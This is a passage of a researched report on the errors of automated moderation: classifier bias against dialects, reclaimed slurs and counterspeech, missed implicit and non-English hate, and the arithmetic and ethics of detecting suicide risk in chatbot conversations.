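The gap doesn't depend entirely on the dialect software. In a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, the classifier trained on Davidson's data was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by White people. That comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't test.

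To test whether annotators contributed to the problem, Sap's team had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. The share that workers found personally offensive fell from 26.9% to 18.0% in the race condition, while naming the dialect made no significant difference.

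The texts were the same, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the writer. But the experiment can't show which labels were right. The researchers point out that some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and those annotators could have excused real insults.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also cites 2019 work that found bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

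More recently, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an older open classifier still widely used. The classifier's average toxicity score for texts in African American English was 1.8 times its average for texts in standard American English. For "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. Ratios of average scores don't show how many harmless posts would exceed a platform's threshold, and a very large ratio can come from two very small scores.

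The evidence on dialect is indirect for language models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. These models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for texts in African American English, and often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. A chatbot trained this way could learn to avoid the dialect, but this doesn't show that it would also flag other people's posts in the dialect.

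### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify, because the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and hateful from another. According to the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the early study *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) showed that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ speech.

More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that toxicity ratings varied greatly between classifiers. One rated gay men's slang as the most toxic, while another, HateBERT, rated bisexual women's slang as the most toxic. Examples with reclaimed slurs received the worst ratings overall, but drag expressions such as "throw shade" were sometimes rated just as badly.

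*Policy Over Purpose* tested Perspective and eight systems based on language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. WildGuard flagged all of these, though its developers had designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community's majority labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed by Black people, nearly every kappa was below zero. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed", and only when the prompt included detailed definitions.

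The low agreement is partly due to the labels. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 members of the communities annotated the posts. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. No system could agree closely with the majority labels of annotators who disagreed this much. The annotators' explanations in interviews suggested that the disagreement came from differences in their personal histories.

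Annotators also said whether they would report each post if the writer belonged to the targeted group and if the writer didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders. The errors therefore come largely from classifying text without information about who wrote it, although the definitions also seldom mention reclaimed use. Most of the language models tested date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, but they would still lack that information if given only the text.

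### Quotation and counterspeech

The sentence "It is cruel to tell anyone that 'people of your faith do not belong here'" repeats hostile words to reject them. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and counterspeech often mentions the hate speech it responds to.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with replies written by experts:

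| Classifier | Counterspeech called hateful | Hate speech missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The test was small, so GPT-4's 8.9% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way. The mistakes also overlapped with the bias against identity words. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 12% of replies defending Jewish people but only about 1% of replies defending women.

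The texts included replies to both hate and misinformation. GPT-4 was asked separately whether each text used the harmful words or only mentioned them. When it answered incorrectly, it also misclassified the reply as harmful 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it answered correctly.

The team then changed the prompt to explain the distinction, give some examples, and tell the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's false positive rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The model could make the distinction once the prompt explained it, so much of the error came from instructions that didn't say how to treat quotations.

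The new prompt also reduced the share of hate speech that GPT-4 caught, from 80.0% to 77.6%. Per thousand texts of each kind, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 73 fewer replies and missed 24 more hateful posts. On a platform with more than three hateful posts for every such reply, the total number of errors would rise. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could present hateful messages as counterspeech to get them past the classifier.

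Commercial services were still making these mistakes in 2024. In their audit of five such services, Hartmann and colleagues sorted a sample of 928 false positives by cause. These are the shares for the four kinds of speech discussed here:

| Wrongly flagged text | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
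| Counterspeech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The shares depend on how much of each kind of speech the test data contained, so they aren't error rates. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed language doesn't mean it handles such language well, because it had misclassified most of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs. The researchers also judged between 2% and 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful.

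### What wrongful flags do to people

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the platform does with it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". A website that deletes high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay life. If the website instead reviews every comment before publishing it, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

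People from several minorities report that platforms moderate them more heavily. Chance and colleagues cite research in which Black, trans and gender-queer users experienced disproportionate removals, inconsistent enforcement and "shadow banning", in which a platform reduces a user's reach without telling them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Heung and others in which users experienced the wrongful censorship of posts about disability as discrimination. Some withdrew from platforms or began to censor themselves, and platforms' error rates don't include the posts that people decided not to write.

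These accounts are good evidence of how wrongful removal affects people, but weaker evidence of how often classifiers cause it. Human moderators make mistakes too, and other users can trigger a removal by reporting a post. Users often can't tell whether a classifier, a moderator or a report led to the removal of their post.

Platforms have better data but publish little of it. Meta admitted in January 2025 that one to two in ten of its recent enforcement actions may have been mistakes. That figure covered all its rules together, so outsiders can't tell from it whose posts Meta had wrongly removed. Sometimes they learn about such errors only from leaks. York and McSherry recall that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents showing mistakes by Meta's software for detecting terrorist content.

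### What the remedies cost

Balancing the training data takes little effort, and it barely changed the model's performance on ordinary comments in the experiment by Dixon's team at Jigsaw. But the team had to choose the identity terms by hand. This approach can't correct a bias against words that nobody thought to list, and a dialect or fast-changing slang has too many words to list.

Someone has to identify a writer's dialect before annotators can be told about it. Sap's team did this with software trained on the locations of tweets and US census data on race. Telling annotators a writer's likely race can also mislead them, because not everyone who uses African American English is Black.

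Raising the threshold for flagging speech reduces false positives of every kind but misses more hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested hate speech detectors in several languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. Full automation would therefore remove a lot of harmless speech or leave up a lot of hate speech.

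Information about the speaker would help most with reclaimed slurs, but it is also the most intrusive to collect. In their paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a successor consider who is speaking, who is targeted and what came before. They say it should report when this information is missing instead of scoring the text as though context didn't matter. They acknowledge that this would mean holding more personal data about the people least able to bear the risk.

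A platform that wanted to let gay users reclaim a slur would need to know which of its users are gay. If that information leaked, it could do far more harm than a deleted post, especially to people who have not told their families. The platform could ask users to declare their identity, but anyone could lie, and guessing it from their posts would be invasive and unreliable.

The benefit would also be limited. When the community annotators were told to assume that a writer belonged to the group, their agreement (alpha) on whether to report the post was only 0.18, barely above the 0.15 for outsiders. Showing the classifier the surrounding thread instead would reveal less about who the writer is, and could indicate whether the person addressed took a remark as a joke.

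### Why equal treatment has more than one meaning

Even if a platform could measure its errors for every group, it would have to decide which of them to equalise. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts. In group A, 10% of the posts break the rules, and in group B 2% do. The classifier treats the groups identically in one sense, since it catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in both:

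| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 20 |
| Violations flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

A flag on a post from group B is much more likely to be wrong than a flag on a post from group A. To reach the same precision for both groups without missing more violations, the classifier could wrongly flag only nine of group B's 980 harmless posts, or 0.9%. A harmless post from group A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

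The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If π is the share of a group's posts that break the rules, then:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / false positive rate

If a classifier has the same recall and false positive rate for both groups, its precision can be equal only if π, the share of posts that are violations, is also equal. The exceptions are a classifier that never flags a harmless post and one that never catches a violation. A better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, but when π differs between the groups, it still can't equalize all three measures unless it makes no false positives.

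High overall accuracy can hide a high rate of wrongly flagged harmless speech. When Sap's team trained a classifier on Davidson's data, it was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), but it wrongly flagged a far larger share of the non-offensive tweets in African American English. This was possible because nearly all the test tweets in that dialect were labelled "offensive". The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, and all its errors together made up 5.7% of the tweets in the dialect, so the non-offensive tweets can have been at most about 12% of the total. The precision of the "offensive" label must then have been at least about 94%. A moderator checking the flags would therefore have found few mistakes, even though almost half of the harmless tweets in the dialect were flagged.

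The false positive rate seems the better measure of whether a platform treats writers fairly, because it describes the risk that someone who follows the rules will be flagged. Precision is more useful for planning moderators' work. Both measures depend on annotators' labels, however, and annotators who mistake a dialect for rudeness will overestimate how often its speakers break the rules.

Different rates of toxicity don't explain every gap between groups. In Jigsaw's template test, half of the sentences for each identity were toxic, so a classifier could have had both equal precision and equal error rates across identities. The model's high scores for harmless sentences about gay people were mistakes.

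## Harmful speech missed

A classifier that wrongly flags "I am a gay man" can also miss an attack on gay people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* attributes both errors to software judging a message by its wording rather than by what the message does. Classifiers also miss threats and signs that a writer is in distress, but the most realistic measurements concern hate speech.

### Hostility without hostile words

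A classifier that has learned to detect abusive words can miss what researchers call implicit hate, meaning hostility towards a group without openly abusive wording. For example, "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" contains no slur, swear word or threat, though most people would understand its hostility at once.

In their 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues measured how much hate speech each one missed. They used one dataset of mostly explicit hate (Civil Comments) and two of mostly implicit hate (SBIC, written by people, and ToxiGen, partly written by a language model):

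| Service | Explicit (Civil Comments) | Implicit (SBIC) | Implicit (ToxiGen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 8% | 25% | 52% |
| Google | 2% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 53% | 33% |
| Perspective | 21% | 55% | 75% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Text length doesn't explain the gap. Civil Comments has unusually long texts, but the services also missed only 4% to 21% of the short, explicit posts in HateXplain. OpenAI's 33% miss rate on ToxiGen is probably an error. Half of those texts were hateful, and the audit gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. Google's miss rates were low mainly because it flagged so many texts, including 58% of the harmless ones in Civil Comments.

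Some of the misses came from the threshold for flagging a text. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. It would score a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

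The team also examined 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain, using a method that estimates how much each word raised or lowered the score. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate. In another 8% to 15%, the service didn't recognise the expression used for the group. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "respect" often lowered the score, so the polite opening of the sentence about faith might help it pass as harmless. The team judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful.

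Researchers often leave implicit hate out of their work. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a systematic review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, and 20 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. These figures don't measure how often the classifiers failed, but a classifier can score well on a test that contains little implicit hate and still miss most implicit hate in use.

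### Meaning outside the message

Readers can recognize some messages as hostile only if they know something that the text doesn't mention. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021), Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.18 to a sentence containing a slur for journalists that is common in Indian online debate. Replacing the slur with a plain English phrase of the same meaning raised the score to 0.71. Coded language also depends on shared knowledge, and its meaning can change before anyone has labelled examples of it.

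In other cases, such as "Catch them and throw them all in prison", the missing information may be in an earlier message. Annotators who see only the comment lack that information too. If they label the comment harmless because they can't identify the target, a classifier that also labels it harmless is scored as correct. Tests on isolated texts can therefore understate how much hate depends on context.

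*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives a made-up example from outside hate speech. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. No classifier could distinguish the two cases by the words alone. The researchers found no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so it is unclear how well current systems would handle them. They argue that software should read whole conversations, though two of the three researchers work for a company that builds such systems. They acknowledge that this would mean analysing more of people's ordinary private messages.

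### A representative day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers find hate speech among ordinary posts in *HateDay*. They started with all 375 million tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, which other researchers had collected about ten minutes after posting. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets using detailed guidelines. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

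The team compared classifiers by average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that ranks texts at random scores about the same as the share of hateful texts in the data. These are the averages across models, languages and countries:

| Test data | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| HateCheck and its multilingual version | 87.2% |
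| Existing research datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | 9.4% |

The score falls so steeply largely because hate is rare, so false positives outnumber correct flags, as on the hypothetical platform with a million posts. Random ranking would score about 0.7% on HateDay, so 9.4% is more than ten times better than chance, but it is still far too low for a platform to delete posts automatically.

The harmless majority also contains many posts that are easy to mistake for hate. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets from the best classifier for each language or country. A benchmark with similar numbers of hateful and merely offensive posts would hide most of this problem.

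Recall was poor too. The best classifier could not achieve both precision and recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples. The hateful tweets it ranked too low were disproportionately about politics in ten of the samples, and about gender in seven.

The definition of hate speech may explain some of these misses, but not all. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German. Most definitions behind existing datasets don't cover politics, so a classifier could miss such tweets while applying its own definition correctly. But the classifiers also did badly in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, where many of the same researchers labelled tweets from that day under Twitter's own policy, which doesn't list political groups as protected. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than any in the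 first study, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones.

### Languages with little training data

On HateDay, the best classifiers averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain this gap, since English has the most data but its best score was only 10.1%, compared with 37.7% for French. Across the 12 samples, scores correlated with how well existing datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (0.76), but not significantly with the amount of labelled data. The evidence is limited, with only 12 samples and only 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan one, but it suggests that collecting more of the same data may not help much.

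In the best-known example of the gap between languages, from Ghosh and colleagues, Perspective scored a short sentence 0.10 when it contained an abusive Hindi word and 0.97 when it contained the equivalent English insult. The rest of the sentence was in English, as is common in Indian posts, so the example reveals a problem with mixed language more than with Hindi itself. When *HateCheckHIn* (2022) tested three models on Hindi, Perspective was the most accurate. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025) notes that Hindi was the only Indian language that either Perspective or Llama Guard 3 supported.

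Newer multilingual models do better, but not in every language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems on HateCheck texts in eleven languages. The first figure in each cell below is the share of implicit hate that a system missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts resembling hate that it flagged:

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
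| Keyword list | 61% / 53% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42% / 52% | 52% / 44% | 19% / 58% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 9% / 26% | 63% / 29% | 77% / 20% |
| PolyGuard | 1% / 61% | 16% / 69% | 40% / 57% |

PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless texts. A fairer measure is how often a system scores a hateful text above a harmless one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. PolyGuard did so 87% of the time in English and 54% in Hindi. On a comparable measure, individual native speakers reached 99% in English and 92% in Hindi.

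A larger model didn't close the gap. In nine of the languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked texts much better than a smaller version (81% against 65% on average), but it was barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. Differences this large can't be due to chance. By the paper's calculation, if ten languages had the same true error rate of 10%, with 100 texts each, the best and worst would typically differ by about 9 points, whereas Qwen3Guard's miss rates in English and Hindi differ by 68. However, both guard models were built to screen requests to chatbots, so a model designed for social media might do better.

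Weakness in a language can lead to false alarms as well as missed hate. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), the language model Claude did worse in Greek than in English or French mainly because it flagged too many texts. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, and the slang tests were hardest, which suggests that the models lacked local knowledge as well as vocabulary.

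Developers often try to make up for scarce data in one language by using data from others. Some translate the data, but translation adds errors of its own, according to the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026). Others train one model on many languages at once. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, found that this can make detection worse in the languages where it most needs improvement. When they combined training data from 14 languages, F1 rose by 2 points in English but fell by 12 in Hindi, 13 in Bengali and 16 in both Persian and Malay, compared with models trained on one language each.

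Combining only languages that had helped each other in earlier tests worked better. F1 rose by 5 points in Hindi and 3 in Persian. The researchers chose these groups using results on the same test data, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on other data.

### When platforms failed to stop hate

The gravest examples of failed moderation are from Myanmar and Ethiopia. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2018 human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR, which concluded that Facebook hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to stir up division and incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems had failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified such posts.

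Both reports are good evidence that moderation failed where violence was taking place, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks better detection would have prevented. Neither is a court finding, and Facebook commissioned BSR's assessment. Missed posts are also only one possible cause of the violence. A platform can amplify a hateful post or employ too few speakers of the language to act on it, and those who organise violence have other ways to spread their message.

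Hate can also drive its targets out of public discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which people felt less safe and trusted a platform less when harmful posts stayed up, and they warn that some may leave. The Pew survey that influenced Jigsaw also suggests that seeing harassment can stop people from posting. Such studies support the idea that abuse silences people, but most rely on self-reports. They also don't compare similar platforms with better and worse detection, so they can't show how many people a better classifier would have kept in the discussion.

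### Does more detection mean less harm?

Detecting more harmful speech can reduce harm only if the platform acts on it. The follow-up to HateDay, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, checked whether Twitter had acted on hateful tweets. Five months after posting, 80% of them were still online. Twitter removed less than the remaining 20%, because some users had deleted their own tweets. After adjusting for other characteristics of the tweets and their authors, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely.

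Difficulty in recognising hate doesn't seem to explain this. Tweets that all three annotators called hateful disappeared about as often as those that only one did (20% and 21%). Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although the sample had too few violent tweets to rule out a moderate difference. Removal was also no higher in German, even though German law at the time required large platforms to remove illegal hate speech.

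The study then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review those at the top. The classifiers were poor at making final decisions but good at ranking, placing about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented only 24.5% of early engagement with hateful tweets, which the researchers used as a stand-in for exposure. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

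That conclusion goes slightly too far, because better detection would still make each moderator more effective. In the simulation, Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because the classifiers were worse at finding hate in Arabic. The cost estimates also assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, which platforms may not manage.

Detection can add to the harm if a platform skips human review, because the platform will wrongly remove some counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, often written by members of the groups it is trying to protect.

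The study cites research that associates online hate with worse mental health and with attacks on refugees in Germany, but these associations don't establish how much harm a platform would prevent by removing more posts. An experiment could test this by hiding hateful posts from some of the people they target and comparing their wellbeing and participation with those of the rest. The browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team was similar, but its main results concerned the time people spent online, not the harm to those under attack.

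## Anger, grief and distress in moderation

Classifiers designed to detect hostility can also flag posts by people describing hostility they have suffered. Someone who reports abuse may write angrily, name their own ethnic group and repeat the insult, and any of these can raise a toxicity score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier that flagged 314 of 4,000 online comments, 118 of them wrongly. These errors included emotionally expressive comments that harassed nobody.

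### Reporting racism

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024) examined real posts from a social media platform for neighbourhoods. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and so did human users. Lee's doctoral thesis on the same subject, *Won't you be my neighbor?* (2023), drew on millions of posts and compared accounts of racism with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race.

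Both kinds of post were negative, so negative tone alone is unlikely to explain the gap. "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" would belong to the comparison group. Adding "because she is Black" would make it an account of racism, with the same anger but also an identity word and a serious accusation. A classifier might react to the identity word, while a neighbour might react to the accusation. People may also write more angrily about racism than about other bad experiences, so tone could still explain part of the gap.

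Some of the flagged posts may have broken a rule, for instance by insulting the person who made the racist remark. But the words added to the test sentence don't attack anyone for belonging to a group, so they give a platform no reason to treat the complaint as hate speech.

Wrongful flags can affect people who only witness them. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who witnessed this kind of suppression took a more negative view of the community and their place in it. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025), in *I'm so sick and tired of this*, describe unique benefits of disclosure on social media for people who have experienced racism. Wrongful flags also harm these writers, who lose those benefits when a platform removes their posts.

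The 2024 study also found that reframing the platform's guidelines made users less likely to silence such accounts, whatever the users' politics. This would have no effect on a trained classifier that does not take the guidelines as input. A platform that uses a language model could try adding a clause such as "People may describe racism they have experienced, even if they are angry or repeat what someone said to them." A similar explanation sharply reduced GPT-4's errors on counterspeech, though the model then missed slightly more hate speech. A model would still have to distinguish an insult from an account of one. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) examines how the language of the two differs.

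A post describing racism can also be a sign that the writer needs help. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* cites research in which Black and Asian American young adults reported depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts after experiencing racism online. A platform that deletes a distressed person's post may also prevent others from replying with support.

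### Detecting suicide risk

Software that detects suicide risk has to measure something narrower than sadness. "I don't know how to go on without my mother" could be an ordinary expression of grief or a sign of danger. An emotion classifier that correctly labelled it "grief" would not show whether the writer was at risk.

OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. It uses these guides to train its models and to measure how well they respond. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

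What happens after a detection depends on the service:

- ChatGPT can pass the conversation to a different model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently.
- Anthropic's chatbot Claude can display a banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains the company's approach, and Blockchain News' *Anthropic enhances AI safeguards for sensitive conversations* describes the classifier that scans conversations and triggers the banner.
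- OpenAI can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, or a person whom an adult user has chosen in advance.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the alerts for adults. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat.

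The reviewers can stop a mistaken message to the contact, but the user hears about the possible alert before the reviewers have looked at the case. Even a false positive that the reviewers catch may therefore make the user more careful about what they write.

Anthropic has separate procedures for reports of danger from users or third parties, and its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. These criteria would help with the sentence about grief, which mentions no plan or time.

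Sending the police to someone's home would be the most intrusive response. It might save a person in immediate danger, but it could frighten or humiliate someone who was only grieving, and it would reveal a private conversation to the state.

### The arithmetic of a rare signal

OpenAI's post gives no precision or recall for its detection of suicide risk. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

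Suppose that 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and that a detector finds 90% of them. Its precision then depends on how often it flags other messages:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 82% |

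In each case, the detector misses 50 messages. Messages from people in immediate danger are rarer than messages with any sign of suicidal thoughts, so a detector built to detect only emergencies would have lower precision at the same error rates.

Human review removes many of the false alarms, but not necessarily enough, so the quality of the software still matters when a person makes the final decision. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms, 405 correct flags and about 500 false ones would remain in the first row. In the second row, the same 405 correct flags would remain, but only 50 false ones.

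The same problem affects estimates of how common suicidal thoughts are. If someone arrived at 0.05% by counting flagged messages, and the false positive rate was 0.02%, two-fifths of the flagged messages would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures, and that its estimates may change materially.

### When a false alarm is worth the risk

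A missed case can end in a death, so it may seem obvious that a service should tolerate almost any number of false alarms. But the cost of a miss is the harm that the response would have prevented, and a helpline banner won't prevent every death. Let b be the harm that a response prevents, on average, when the danger is real, and c the harm it does when there is no danger. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the response is worthwhile when:

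p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

The ratios below are invented, but they illustrate why one threshold can't suit every response:

| Response | Benefit if right, compared with harm if wrong | Minimum probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show a helpline | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Alert a relative or friend | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Send the police | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If a service treated all flagged messages alike, the detector with 4% precision would justify showing a helpline but not alerting anyone. The one with 31% would also justify alerting a relative, and only the one with 82% would justify sending the police. The precision needed to send the police depends on a judgement about how harmful a police visit is, which can't be settled with software or a larger dataset.

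Deleting a post is a poor response to distress, even when a classifier has identified the distress correctly. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, which is mainly about advice on safer drug use, cites research suggesting that moderating discussions of self-harm may silence helpful conversations and make support harder to find. A platform may still have to remove posts that encourage others to harm themselves, so its rules need to distinguish encouragement from requests for help.

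### Does detection help?

The case for detection is strongest when a person tells a chatbot something they have told nobody else, because no friend or moderator can step in if the software misses it. OpenAI says expert guidance treats social connection as one of the most important protections against suicide, which is a good reason to put the user in touch with someone they trust.

Detection also makes human review possible. Even in the first row of the precision table, reviewers would see 90% of the worrying messages by reading about 1% of all messages.

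There is some evidence that chatbots' replies have improved. Clinicians who reviewed replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. These figures measure the quality of the replies, not the share of people at risk whom the software detects.

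OpenAI's standards also leave room for disagreement. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If two clinicians rejected the same share of replies, they would agree at least half the time by chance, so even 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa of at most 0.54.

OpenAI's two posts don't report whether people got help earlier or whether fewer came to harm, and the announcement of Trusted Contact gives no false alarm rate. A trial could offer the feature to a random half of willing users first, then compare how many in each half sought help and how many stopped confiding in the chatbot.

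### What the law requires of chatbots

A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol that includes such referrals.

From July 2027, the California law also requires operators to report each year how many referrals they made. The count will include false alarms and leave out everyone the software missed. An operator could double the count by lowering the software's threshold, without helping any more people in danger.

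### Inferring what someone feels

Employers, insurers and governments may want to know people's emotions for reasons other than helping them. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) sets out fifty considerations for anyone who builds or uses software to detect emotions. One of its main arguments is that no system should claim to determine a person's emotional state from what they write. At best, a system captures what the writer is trying to convey or what readers perceive.

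Mohammad also warns against assuming that individuals match the average. A system assessing one person usually has little data about them, so it relies on patterns in data from other people. It may then misclassify the emotions of someone who expresses them in an unusual way, as some autistic people do. Trends across tens of thousands of posts are more reliable, though Mohammad still recommends using the software as one source of evidence among several.

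Mohammad thinks emotion recognition could be useful in health care. People tend to remember poorly how they felt over the past month, so software could help patients keep a record for their clinicians. The clinician would combine this record with other information and make the decision. Mohammad opposes letting current systems make decisions that could harm people's lives.

More accurate software would answer only some of these objections. One of Mohammad's examples of misuse is an insurer that raises a person's premium because their social media posts suggest a mental illness. With better accuracy, fewer customers would pay for an illness they don't have, but the insurer would still discover private information about customers who are ill and use it against them.

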